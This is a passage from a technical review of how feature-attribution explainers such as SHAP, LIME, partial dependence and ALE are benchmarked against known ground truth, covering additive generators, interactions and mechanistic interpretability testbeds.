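An explainer can also go wrong by finding structure that isn't there. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) introduced iBreakDown, an explainer that looks for interactions. For each feature, it sets that feature to the explained row's value in every row of the table and records how much the average prediction changes. It then does the same for each pair of features. A pair's interaction is the difference between the pair's change and the sum of the two single changes. The explanation shows a pair as an interaction when this difference is larger than either single change.

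The iBreakDown experiment used 28 tables with yes/no outcomes and explained 50 rows of each. One of the four models per table was a boosted model with two-leaf trees, which can't contain interactions on the scale where the trees' outputs are added. iBreakDown still reported at least one interaction in 205 of the 1,400 explanations of these models. These explanations were concentrated in 8 of the 28 tables. For three of those tables, about spam, electricity prices and bank marketing, every explanation of the boosted model contained an interaction.

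Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data, but correlations cannot be the cause, at least on the additive scale, because their algorithm overwrites whole columns without regard to the other features, as partial dependence does. When the model is a sum of curves, the effect of a pair of features is therefore exactly the sum of their single effects, however strongly the features correlate.

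The scale is a better suspect. The paper's worked example, about survival on the *Titanic*, explains probabilities, and the benchmark probably did the same, although the paper doesn't say so. Take the earlier model with log-odds of −4 + 2x_1 + 2x_2, and suppose that each feature is 1 in a tenth of the rows, independently of the other. For a row where both are 1, iBreakDown would compute:

| | Log-odds | Probability |
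|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | −3.6 | 0.041 |
| Change when one feature is set to 1 | 1.8 | 0.116 |
| Change when both are set to 1 | 3.6 | 0.459 |
| Left over as interaction | 0 | 0.23 |

On the probability scale, the leftover 0.23 is twice as large as either single effect, so iBreakDown would report an interaction between x_1 and x_2. That report would be correct, because this model is additive only in log-odds. Rerunning the benchmark on log-odds would be a decisive test. The interactions in all 205 explanations should disappear, apart from rounding error.

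## Experiments that explain a separate black box

The studies in this section differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty over whether a mismatch between the explanation and the ground truth comes from the explainer or the black box. Some assume that the black box learned the right function, while others measure what it learned. None generates its outcomes from a boosted additive model.

### Benchmarks that trust the black box

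XAI-Bench (2021) and OpenXAI (2022) are the best-known early benchmarks of this type for tabular data. XAI-Bench draws its features from distributions with known formulas, so it can compute reference Shapley values. OpenXAI draws its rows from several Gaussian clusters and derives a reference attribution for each cluster. *XAI-Units* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that the proof supporting OpenXAI's reference assumes the most accurate possible model. Neither XAI-Bench nor OpenXAI can separate an explainer's error from the trained model's error.

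Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise both for defining the truth independently of the model, and for defining it globally when the explainers describe single predictions. *XAI-Units* adds that equally accurate models can work differently, so a reference derived from the data is trustworthy only alongside a handcrafted model. It therefore pairs each simulated dataset with a perfectly accurate handcrafted model. This solves the blame problem, but because the model is no longer trained, the test becomes an instance of design A.

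In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested explainers on trained networks. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. Nothing else in the images predicts the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using the alteration. About 70% of their networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On those, SHAP did best of five explainers, but it placed only 69% of its attribution on the altered region, which covered 40% of the image on average. The networks' high accuracy rules out most of the black-box error. The protocol below applies the same reasoning to tables.

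### Three regimes and one kind of network

A newer benchmark has the old problem. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, simulated 5,000 rows with 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the outcome is the class with the highest score after some noise:

- **Linear:** each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- **Sparse nonlinear:** the scores are sin(x_0) + x_1², x_2x_3 + x_4 and cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3².
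- **Interaction:** the scores are x_0x_1 + x_2, x_3x_4 + x_5 and x_0x_3 + x_1x_4.

The other features are noise. Katakam doesn't state how strongly the features correlate. The black box is a neural network with four hidden layers. The main score is the rank correlation between true and reported attributions, averaged over correctly classified test rows and four seeds.

| | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
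|---|---|---|---|
| Network's test accuracy | 92.1% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

AGOP-IxG, the paper's own method, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that keeps the directions in which the network's output varies most across the training data, and then by the feature's distance from its mean. It ranks first in all three regimes, though it barely beats SHAP in the sparse one. LIME is a close second in the linear regime but last in the other two. The other three methods stay in nearly the same order across regimes.

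The scores are low, but most explainers can't score high against this reference. In the linear regime, 15 features have a true attribution of exactly zero, so they tie. An explainer that gives them small, unequal attributions can't score above 0.76, even if it ranks the five real features perfectly and puts all 15 below them. In the sparse regime, where each class score uses only two or three features, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.62. This range assumes the usual treatment of ties and a reference based on one class's score, as in the linear regime. AGOP-IxG and SHAP may both be close to this limit.

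The reference also defines the true attribution in the nonlinear regimes as the gradient of the true score times the feature's value. For the term x_1² at x_1 = 2, this gives 8, while the correct interventional SHAP value is 3. Gradient times input would score perfectly on the true formula, so its score of 0.40 must come from the network.

Part of that gap comes from the reference rather than from an error by the network. Adding the same function to all three class scores doesn't change any outcome, so the data determine only the differences between the scores. A feature that raises all three scores equally has no influence on the class, but it still receives credit in the reference.

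The networks also reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels, so they must have learned patterns that the formulas don't contain. AGOP-IxG puts less of its attribution on the noise features than any other method. In the linear regime it puts 7% there, compared with 16% for SHAP. We can't tell from this benchmark whether the network uses those features. If it does, the filter makes the explanation match the data better but the model less well. Katakam excludes misclassified rows because the network may have used other features on them, but it may have done the same on correctly classified rows.

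### Curves measured against a known function

Heiß and colleagues can separate the two errors because they also apply each explainer to the true function. All their tuned models predicted better than a linear regression.

They also repeated the fits with more training data. In their example with a correlation of 0.9 between x_1 and x_2, these are the mean squared errors of the curves for x_1, computed on held-out rows:

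| Tuned model and curve | 1,250 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| GAM with pairwise terms, partial dependence | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| XGBoost, partial dependence | 0.301 | 0.180 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.047 | 0.005 |

With eight times as many rows, XGBoost's ALE error falls by almost 90%, but its partial dependence error falls by only 40%. More data from the same distribution adds few of the unlikely rows on which partial dependence evaluates the model.

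The simulation also included features with no effect. For one of them, a tuned XGBoost model had an error of 0.002 with partial dependence and 0.003 with ALE. An XGBoost model that Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted had an error of 0.002 with partial dependence and 0.085 with ALE. ALE adds up many small steps in the prediction, and overfitted trees have many spurious steps.

The choice of rows for the curves mattered less than expected. Computing them on the training data introduced no noticeable bias, and averaging them over five cross-validation models reduced the variance, especially for overfitted models.

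### Letting the black box supply the reference

Another way around the blame problem is to measure the explanation against the black box's own responses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for a network trained on about four million rows. The outcome is positive if

0.5 · sin(πx_1/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx_2/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx_3/2) > 0.6

where each feature takes values on an even grid from 0 to 1. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98. The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's prediction when the feature drops by one grid step of 0.01. The score is the overlap between the true and reported shares of importance, where 1 is perfect:

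| Gradient | LORE | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

(LORE explains predictions with rules, which the study converted into importances. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those at a baseline.)

The network's mistakes can't distort this comparison, since the reference describes the network as it is. The ranking is still weak evidence of which explainer is better. The reference is the change over one small step, which is almost the gradient, so the gradient ranks first by definition. At x_1 = 1, the first sine curve peaks and contributes 0.5 to the sum, but its importance under this reference is close to zero because the curve is flat there. Integrated gradients, applied to the sum from a baseline of zero, would correctly report the 0.5.

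### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also compare explanations with the black box, but they score whole curves. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add the curves, and measure how well the sum predicts the black box's output on unseen rows. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

The study covers 13 real datasets and 9 simulated designs. The simulated signal combines an additive part and an interaction part. The additive part includes a line, a sine wave, a parabola and an S-shaped curve, and the interaction part is x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + 0.8x_5x_6. Each design has 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features. Five designs have independent features and interaction shares from 0 to 75%, three have feature correlations of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 with a 20% interaction weight, and one has a numeric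 outcome. The black boxes are random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. Their average AUC on the real classification data is 0.917.

On the real datasets, the average scores were:

| Explainer | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

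SHAP did best and LIME worst, while partial dependence and ALE were too close to rank. Much of LIME's deficit is due to scale, because its regression shrinks the slopes. Applying one multiplier per feature recovers most of the loss.

Whether SHAP or partial dependence does better depends on the correlation between features. When features are independent, Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of any model. Accordingly, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

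A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose the black box is exactly x_1x_2, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. The partial dependence curves are flat, because the average of x_2 is zero, and they score 0. ALE and the averaged SHAP values both give each feature the curve 0.3(x² − 1), and the two curves together score 0.70, because x_1 and x_2 tend to have the same sign, so their product is usually large when their squares are. Partial dependence correctly describes what happens when one feature changes alone, but the score is higher for curves that also use the correlation. The calculation can't explain everything, since ALE ties with SHAP here but trailed it by 0.085 on the real data. If the black box were additive, all three methods would score 1 at any correlation.

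The accuracy of the partial dependence curves also depended on the type of black box. At a correlation of 0.85, the curves scored 0.91 for random forests and 0.89 for gradient boosting, but only 0.62 for support vector machines and 0.54 for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that smooth models extrapolate more wildly to the unrealistic rows that partial dependence creates, but they didn't test this.

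They removed one real dataset, magic_telescope, because the partial dependence curves of its support vector machine predicted far worse than a constant, and this result dominated the averages. Removing it makes partial dependence look safer than it was. As they acknowledge, it also discards the clearest example on real data of the failure their theory predicts. They could have kept the dataset by reporting results per model or using medians.

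The black box's prediction error can't affect this score, because the target is the black box's own output. A low score can still mean that the model has interactions that no set of curves could express. With independent features, the partial dependence score shows how much of the model is additive and so gives an upper limit, but on the real data 48% of the other methods' results exceeded it. The score is also insensitive to differences between attributions. It couldn't separate interventional TreeSHAP from the program's alternative version, as their scores differed by 0.0004.

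### A reference built from importance scores

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) at Mälardalen University and Drexel University studied flight delay prediction. They grouped real European flights into six clusters, picked 300 flights from each, and made 100 slightly altered copies of each flight, which gave 180,000 rows. They assigned each copy a random delay from its cluster's range, so no known function relates single features to the delay. The correlations in the data come from the real flights.

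The black box is XGBoost. The reference is a second model, AddCBR, which averages the delays of the three most similar flights and weights the features by XGBoost's importance scores when it measures similarity. The two models had similar mean absolute errors, 0.152 and 0.167. AddCBR then attributes to each feature

(feature value × importance) · constant

with the constant chosen so that the attributions add up to the prediction.

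This formula doesn't describe how either model predicts. Suppose floor area has an importance of 0.8 and age has an importance of 0.2. If the predicted price of a fifty-year-old house of 120 square metres is 325,000, the formula attributes about +294,000 to floor area and +31,000 to age, even if greater age lowers the predicted price. Measuring the area in square feet would reduce the attribution for age to about +3,000.

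SHAP's rankings agreed with the reference slightly better than LIME's, scoring 0.852 against 0.844 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. This is weak evidence for SHAP because the reference is itself a questionable explanation. The comparison also can't separate errors in the explainer, the black box and the reference.

A second test in the paper is better because it queries XGBoost directly. Islam and colleagues multiplied single feature values by two to six and recorded how much the prediction changed. Changing SHAP's top five features shifted the prediction by 27% on average, and changing its bottom five shifted it by 16%, compared with 21% and 18% for LIME. The larger gap favours SHAP, although a value multiplied by six may lie far outside the data.

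### A protocol for design B

The following procedure, with a boosted additive model as the generator, combines the useful parts of these studies.

1. **Fit the generator.** Boost one-feature base learners on a real table, and call the result f. Make one version with splines and one with stumps, so that the test doesn't favour one type of black box. Start with a numeric outcome. Selbæk and Hammer found that tree ensembles often predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite log-odds.
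2. **Add null features.** Besides the features that boosting never selected, include a shuffled copy of a selected feature, which is unrelated to everything, and a noisy copy, which has no effect but correlates with a real cause.
3. **Vary the correlation and keep f fixed.** Use the real rows once. Then simulate rows with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 by drawing correlated normal values and replacing each with the real feature value of the same rank. Refitting f at each level would change the true effects along with the correlation.
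4. **Generate outcomes and train.** Add noise to f, scaled to the same share of the variance at every level. Tune a tree ensemble and a neural network on separate data. Include an additive model as a control, since it should recover the curves most easily.
5. **Check the black box without the explainer.** Compare its predictions with f on fresh rows and on the rows that the explainer queries. Change each null feature alone and record whether the predictions move. Also check whether the effect of one feature depends on another, which never happens in f.
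6. **Run each explainer on f and on the black box.** Use the same background rows and settings, and compute the correct answer in the explainer's own terms. The run on f also catches software traps. In regression mode, for example, the standard LIME program stores a second copy of its coefficients with the signs reversed, and Selbæk and Hammer found that the obvious way of reading them picks the wrong copy.
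7. **Repeat with new seeds.** Draw new rows and outcomes and retrain the black box at least 30 times, as Heiß and colleagues did. The standard error of the average is then about 18% of the variation between runs. Rerun the explainer on a fixed black box as well, to measure its own randomness.

The accuracy check in step 5 can also show that the black box uses a particular feature. Following the logic of Zhou and colleagues, the black box must be using a feature if its error is lower than any model could reach without that feature. Suppose f is the sum of two standard normal features with correlation ρ. A model that ignores one of them can't have a mean squared error below 1 − ρ², measured against f. This limit is 0.91 at a correlation of 0.3, 0.64 at 0.6 and 0.19 at 0.9. The more strongly the features correlate, the more accurate the black box has to be before a missing effect can be treated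 as the explainer's error.

The two runs in step 6 then help to locate the error:

| Error on f | Error on the black box | Black box on the queried rows | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Close to f | The explainer or its settings |
| Small | Large | Far from f | The black box |
| Small | Large | Close to f | The black box's slopes, or an explainer that struggles with less regular models |
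| Small | Small | Far from f | Errors that happen to cancel in the average |

The third case mostly concerns gradients and ALE, because a tree ensemble can closely approximate a smooth curve with small steps and still have the wrong slopes.

Thirty repeats on one table show only how reliable the result is for that table. Selbæk and Hammer averaged all the runs on a dataset into one value before testing for differences, so that twenty splits of the same rows didn't count as twenty independent results. A test of design B should do the same, so it needs a dozen or so generators from different real tables before it can rank explainers in general.

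## Interactions and the step from tables to deep networks

Additive generators contain no interactions. The third premise was that an explainer's score on additive models indicates how it behaves on the models people need explained, but most of those models contain interactions.

### A model that is all interaction

Consider the model f = x_1x_2, where the two features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts 1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ, so its average prediction is 0.

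Whether we set x_1 to 1 or to −1 in every row, the prediction is 1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half. The partial dependence curve of x_1 is therefore flat, and so is that of x_2. ALE is flat too, because raising x_1 from −1 to 1 changes the prediction by +2 in half of the rows and by −2 in the rest.

At the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 above the average. The first feature to become known adds nothing, because the other is still equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the second adds 1. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each feature gets 0.5. The gradient of x_1x_2 is (x_2, x_1), which is (1, 1) at this row.

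The additive model 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 makes a useful comparison, since it also predicts 1 at the row (1, 1) and 0 on average:

| Method | 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 | x_1x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and ALE, centred | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
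| LIME with one bin per value | 1 and 1 | Equal, anywhere from 0 to 2 |
| Permutation importance (whole dataset) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 |

Partial dependence, SHAP and the gradient agree exactly on the sum, but on the product they return 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. All three values are correct because they measure different things. Partial dependence gives the average effect of x_1 over all rows, SHAP gives an equal share of the gap between this prediction and the average, and the gradient gives the slope at this row. The additive test therefore doesn't help someone choose between these methods for a model with interactions.

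LIME's range comes from the kernel width. If a copy with one changed feature has weight w relative to an unchanged copy, and a copy with two changes has weight w², LIME gives each feature 2(1 − w)/(1 + w). This value is 0 if all copies count equally and approaches 2 if only the nearest ones count. In an additive model, the kernel width cancels out of this version of LIME, so an additive test cannot show that the setting matters.

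SHAP returns the same two attributions for both models, but changing x_1 to −1 lowers the sum from 1 to 0 and the product from 1 to −1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. A feature can even get an attribution of zero when it strongly affects the prediction. In the model −0.5x_1 + x_1x_2, the main effect of x_1 at (1, 1) is −0.5 and its share of the interaction is +0.5, so its attribution is 0. Yet changing x_1 to −1 moves the prediction from 0.5 to −0.5.

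Componentwise boosting can't learn the product at all. Take a table with each of the four combinations once. The starting constant is 0, and the residuals are 1 where the features agree and −1 where they differ. The least-squares slope is (−1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 for x_1, and it is 0 for x_2 as well. A stump or a spline does no better, because the residuals average zero at both values of each feature. Every base learner returns the zero function, and the model stays at its starting constant however long the algorithm runs. (In a random sample the combinations would be slightly unbalanced, and boosting would fit that imbalance, which is noise.)

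### How many terms are missing

A model with 20 features can have 20 main effects, 190 pairwise terms and 1,140 three-way terms. Across groups of every size, there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 possible terms, and an additive model can include only the 20 main effects.

Fitted models may rely on far fewer terms than that. To measure how much interaction a classifier contains, Bordt and von Luxburg split its predictions into terms and computed the average number of features per term, weighted by the size of each term's contribution. They tested an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four tables with few features. The amount of interaction varied widely and didn't correspond to accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training rows, had very high interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

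Boosting can include some of the missing terms, for example by using a base learner that fits a smooth surface over two features. At each step, the algorithm searches all pairs for the surface that reduces the residuals most. Bühlmann and Hothorn report that this often predicts much better than MARS, an older method that also searches for interactions. The search is easy with 190 pairs, but the breast tumour data, with 7,129 genes, would have about 25 million. For the product x_1x_2, a base learner that multiplies the two features has a slope of 1 at the first step, and its coefficient reaches 0.90 after 22 steps with ν = 0.1.

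The other option is to limit the size of the trees. According to Bühlmann and Hothorn, trees with three leaves allow interactions between two features, trees with four leaves allow interactions among three, and so on. Depth also limits interactions, because each leaf depends only on the conditions along its own path. XGBoost's usual depth of six therefore allows terms in up to six features, which makes 60,459 possible terms in a table with 20 features. Trees can still miss the product in the balanced table. If the program chooses one split at a time, splitting on either feature first gives no gain, because the average is 0 on both sides of the split.

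Either option makes the model harder to read. A pairwise term needs a heat map instead of a curve, and a term in three features needs a stack of heat maps. If all 190 pairs entered the model, a reader who wanted the effect of age would have to combine one curve with 19 maps. The reference also stops being unique, so a researcher would have to purify it and state the weights, as described earlier.

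On some tables, including pairs of features improves the model enough to justify the extra work. Enouen and Liu modelled hourly demand for rental bikes. A neural network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, a strictly additive model left 17.4%, and an additive model with a few low-order interactions left 6.2%. The interactions help mainly because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work. When they predicted which trees cover a plot of land, the network was 80.4% accurate, the additive model 72.4%, and the model with low-order interactions 82.2%.

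### Errors in formulas with joint terms

Carmichael and Scheirer's 2,000 random formulas are the main test so far that varies interactions systematically. Every explainer's error grew with the number and size of the interaction terms, although no formula had more than half as many interaction terms as features it used. For one plotted formula with two features, x_1 + e^(x_4) + log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1, even SHAP had an average cosine distance of 0.49.

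This growth reflects estimation and numerical problems, because the scoring checks only the total credit given to features that share a term. For x_1x_2 at the row (1, 1), SHAP gives each feature 0.5, which would score no better than giving one feature 1 and the other 0. Partial dependence gives both features 0 and loses points because the total is wrong. The test doesn't measure how explainers divide the credit for an interaction, which is where they differ most.

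### The limit that SHAP and additive models share

SHAP splits larger interaction terms equally among their features, as it does pairwise terms. Each feature gets its main effect from the functional ANOVA decomposition, half of each pairwise term that includes it, a third of each three-feature term that includes it, and so on.

Enouen and Liu use this formula to prove that comparing SHAP values as one feature changes at a time is guaranteed to distinguish between candidate models only if the models contain no interactions. For example, in both the sum and the product above, moving x_1 from 1 to −1 while x_2 stays at 1 changes x_1's attribution from 0.5 to −0.5. The same holds for x_2 when x_1 stays at 1, so plotting one curve per feature this way gives identical curves for two different models.

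An additive model can't express the product either. Conditional SHAP is even more limited when features are correlated, because its averaging then creates interactions in some additive models.

Some explainers return terms for pairs as well as single features. For x_1x_2 at (1, 1), they correctly report main effects of 0 and a pairwise effect of 1. But they spread a three-way interaction across lower-order terms. In x_1x_2x_3, no single feature or pair has an effect of its own, yet at (1, 1, 1) two of these methods give each pair 1/2 and each feature −1/6, and a third gives each pair 1/3 and each feature 0. The terms add up to the prediction of 1 for all three methods, but a reader would see pairwise effects that don't exist.

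Estimating interactions up to the correct order requires a lot of data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard patterns, each of which consists of a single interaction. With up to a million samples for each average, they could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely, but could detect a seven-feature interaction without estimating it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates contained spurious effects involving fewer features.

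Enouen and Liu propose a check based on the shared limit. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and trusting SHAP if that model performs as well as the black box, but being wary if it falls well short. They applied the check to photographs of 200 bird species. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, identified 65.0% correctly, while a network that added up separate contributions from patches of the image identified 33.2%. Allowing interactions within blocks of 2 × 2 patches raised this to 45.8%, and blocks of 3 × 3 raised it to 46.8%.

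They conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the image network. The size of the gap is less certain because, as they note, part of it may come from the difficulty of training additive image models. A SHAP explanation of a single photograph doesn't lose accuracy as a result, since its attributions still add up to the network's output, but it can't show how that output would change if several patches changed together.

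The check can mislead on tables too. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models work the same way. The nearest-neighbour classifier, despite all its interactions, would pass easily because the additive model was at least as accurate. A safer version of the check, which Enouen and Liu also mention, is to train the additive model on the black box's *predictions* and measure how closely it matches them.

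### Explaining a network with an additive model

Such an imitation can serve as an explanation. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained additive "students" on the outputs of neural networks and interpreted the students' curves. One kind of student used boosted trees, updating the features in turn, and another used splines. This method would do extremely well in any test with an additive model, because it assumes that the model is additive.

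The first test used an additive formula of eight features plus two noise features. A network with two layers of 512 units learned it well, with a typical error of 0.14, while a network with only eight hidden units had an error of 0.48. For the large network, the students' curves matched the formula, but for the small one they did not. The curves therefore reflected what each network had learned, as an explainer's should, rather than simply the process behind the data.

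Next, Tan and colleagues added three interactions to the formula:

x_1x_2 + |x_3|^(2|x_4|) + sec(x_3x_5x_6)

The students' typical error in imitating the large network rose from 0.07 or 0.08 to 0.35. The effect on the curves depended on the interaction. The curve of x_2 didn't change, because x_1x_2 averages zero at every value of x_2. The curve of x_4 gained a peak, because the second term averages 1/(2|x_4| + 1) over x_3, which is 1 at x_4 = 0 and 1/3 at either end. The students still recovered the curve of x_8, which took part in no interaction. An additive explanation can therefore omit an interaction or present it as a main effect, and a reader can't see either error.

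On real tables, the students imitated the networks at least as well as the curves from other methods did. These are the typical errors for the larger network on two of the five tables:

| Source of the curves | Bike rentals | Loan scores |
|---|---|---|
| Additive student with trees | 0.92 | 1.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 |
| SHAP values, averaged at each feature value | 0.96 | 4.83 |
| Gradient times input, averaged the same way | 1.20 | 5.93 |

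The students have an advantage here because their training minimised this error. SHAP's individual attributions predicted the actual loan scores with an error of 1.99, close to the network's own 1.91, but averaging them into curves raised the error to 5.10. Individual attributions reflect interactions because they vary between rows with the same feature value, and averaging removes that variation.

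Tan and colleagues also tested explanations of a real network without knowing its full workings. They added 1 to the bike rentals wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The student's humidity curve showed the expected bump. Because the planted change is additive, this test checks only main effects, though in a model that has interactions. If the bump had been missing, they would have had to check whether the network had learned it.

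Adding pairwise terms to the student lowered its error on bike rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, closing a little under two thirds of the gap to the network's error of 0.38. Some of the remaining gap involves interactions among three or more features, such as time of day, working day and temperature.

### What else changes with images and text

The networks in these experiments mostly took tables as input, where a column keeps its meaning from row to row. In images and text, what a pixel or word position represents changes from one example to the next, so a reader would learn very little from even a perfectly estimated curve for one of them. The pixel in row 40 and column 60 may show sky in one photograph and part of a beak in the next, so a curve for its brightness averages over unrelated situations. The fifth word of a film review can be anything, and "good" means something else after "not".

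The number of possible terms also becomes too large to enumerate. The shrunken digit images that Carmichael and Scheirer used have only 120 pixels, but these already allow 7,140 pairs and about 10^36 terms in all. To keep the true answer readable, they built a network whose filters each covered two neighbouring pixels without overlapping, which produced 60 pairwise groups and nothing larger. An ordinary image network stacks many layers of overlapping filters, so its output can depend on all the pixels jointly. SHAP's low error of 0.049 on the small network is weak evidence of how well it would explain such a model.

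Inputs also depend on each other much more strongly than most columns of a table do. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal, and grammar restricts which words can follow one another. Replacing one pixel with its value from another photograph creates an image unlike any in the training data. This is not a problem for an additive model, but a network may respond arbitrarily to such an image, and the explainer will attribute that response to the pixel. Selbæk and Hammer's partial dependence curves fitted neural networks poorly at high correlations, which may be a mild case of the same problem in tables.

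Gradient methods have to be tested on smooth curves, but they work better on smooth curves than on many networks. Tan and colleagues computed the gradients of their eight-unit network on a table of telescope measurements. While 99% of the values lay between −5.6 and 6, three were above 1,000 and thirteen below −1,000. These few values raised the typical error of the averaged explanation to 35.4, compared with 1.1 for the additive student. Boosted splines with moderate slopes would not have exposed this weakness. Methods that look for interactions with second derivatives have trouble even when a network has no extreme gradients, because many networks consist of linear pieces on which all second derivatives are zero.

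Finally, a deep network computes its output in stages. An image network might detect edges first, then shapes, then a beak. Attributions to pixels don't describe these stages, and an explainer that only queries the model must give the same explanation for two networks with identical predictions, even if they compute them differently. An additive model computes its output by adding up its curves, so the curves describe both the function and how the model computes it.

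### Does failure carry over?

Carmichael and Scheirer infer that explainers that fail on additive models also fail on black boxes. A neural network can compute a sum of curves, so an explainer that only queries the model and misdescribes additive models must also misdescribe at least some networks. Extending this conclusion to typical networks requires assuming that interactions don't make the explainer's task easier, which is very plausible for errors caused by sampling.

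Some failures don't carry over to networks. Gradient methods fail on boosted stumps, but a network's gradient usually contains information. DeepLIFT uses a network's activations, so it can't run on a table of curves. Much of the apparent failure in earlier experiments came from the reference. A failure is a serious warning about networks only if neither the reference nor an unsuitable test model caused it.

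### Does success carry over?

A method that explains additive models correctly can still fail on models with interactions. Partial dependence is exact on every additive model, but for x_1x_2 it returns two flat curves, which do not show that either feature matters. An additive student model can also recover additive models almost perfectly, but it misses the product entirely.

Success on additive models does establish something, though. In their exact form, partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and the gradient methods are all linear, which means that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If an exact method is right about additive models, it is also right about the additive part of any other model, and any remaining disagreement concerns the interactions. Take the model 3x_1 + x_2 + c·x_1x_2, with features of −1 or 1 as before. At the row (1, 1), the methods report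 these values for x_1:

| c | Partial dependence, centred | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

When the interaction is weak, the choice of method hardly matters. Additive models often come close to the accuracy of black boxes on tables, so c may be small in many practical cases. In those cases, a good score on additive models is real evidence, but it would be much weaker evidence for the bird photographs.

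The argument from linearity covers attributions as they are defined, but programs have to estimate them, and additive models make that unusually easy. Suppose KernelSHAP explains x_1x_2 at a row where both features are 1, and the table also has an independent feature x_3 that the model doesn't use. The program tries only two sets of known features, x_1 alone and x_2 alone. Neither changes the average prediction, so both features get 0. The attributions must add up to 1, so the unused x_3 gets 1. The same two sets would give the exact answer for any additive model with three features. A program can easily try all six sets for three features, which would give the correct 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but it can't try every set of a few hundred pixels.

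A test meant for networks therefore needs interactions of known strength. A researcher could add purified pairwise terms to a boosted generator, raise their share of the variance step by step, and score each feature's attribution against each method's own definition. This would cover tabular networks reasonably well, though it wouldn't recreate shifting pixels or learned stages.

### Networks built around a known computation

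Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study those stages, have their own version of the readable-model test. They aim to explain how a network's internal representations and mechanisms turn inputs into outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how to obtain a network whose correct explanation is known, either by compiling a simple program into its weights or by forcing it to follow a chosen explanation during training.

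Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so that each part of the network carries out a known step. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains, the resulting weights look unlike those of trained networks. InterpBench therefore trains a second transformer to match the compiled one part by part, and penalizes contributions from parts that should play no role. The second network's weights look much more natural, and its circuit, the set of parts and connections that carries out the computation, is still known.

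These networks test whether a method finds the right internal parts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes a six-layer transformer of this kind, trained for 70 hours to work out who receives something in a sentence. Because the circuit is known, one can compute a method's precision and recall. If the circuit has 10 connections and a method reports 12, of which 9 are correct, the method's precision is 75% (9 of 12) and its recall is 90% (9 of 10). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* also uses AI agents to describe what each part does, then compares the descriptions with the original program.

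None of this measures how much an input contributed to a prediction. A network that compares two words has a fully known circuit, but there is still no settled way to divide the credit between the words, just as there was none for x_1x_2. The work closest to the additive test is *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers. Its developers check its explanations on models they built by hand.

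Such networks are also hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to InterpBench. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce its program on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. The eight remaining programs may well have simpler circuits than the others, so a form of the carry-over problem arises here too. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists evaluation among the field's open problems.
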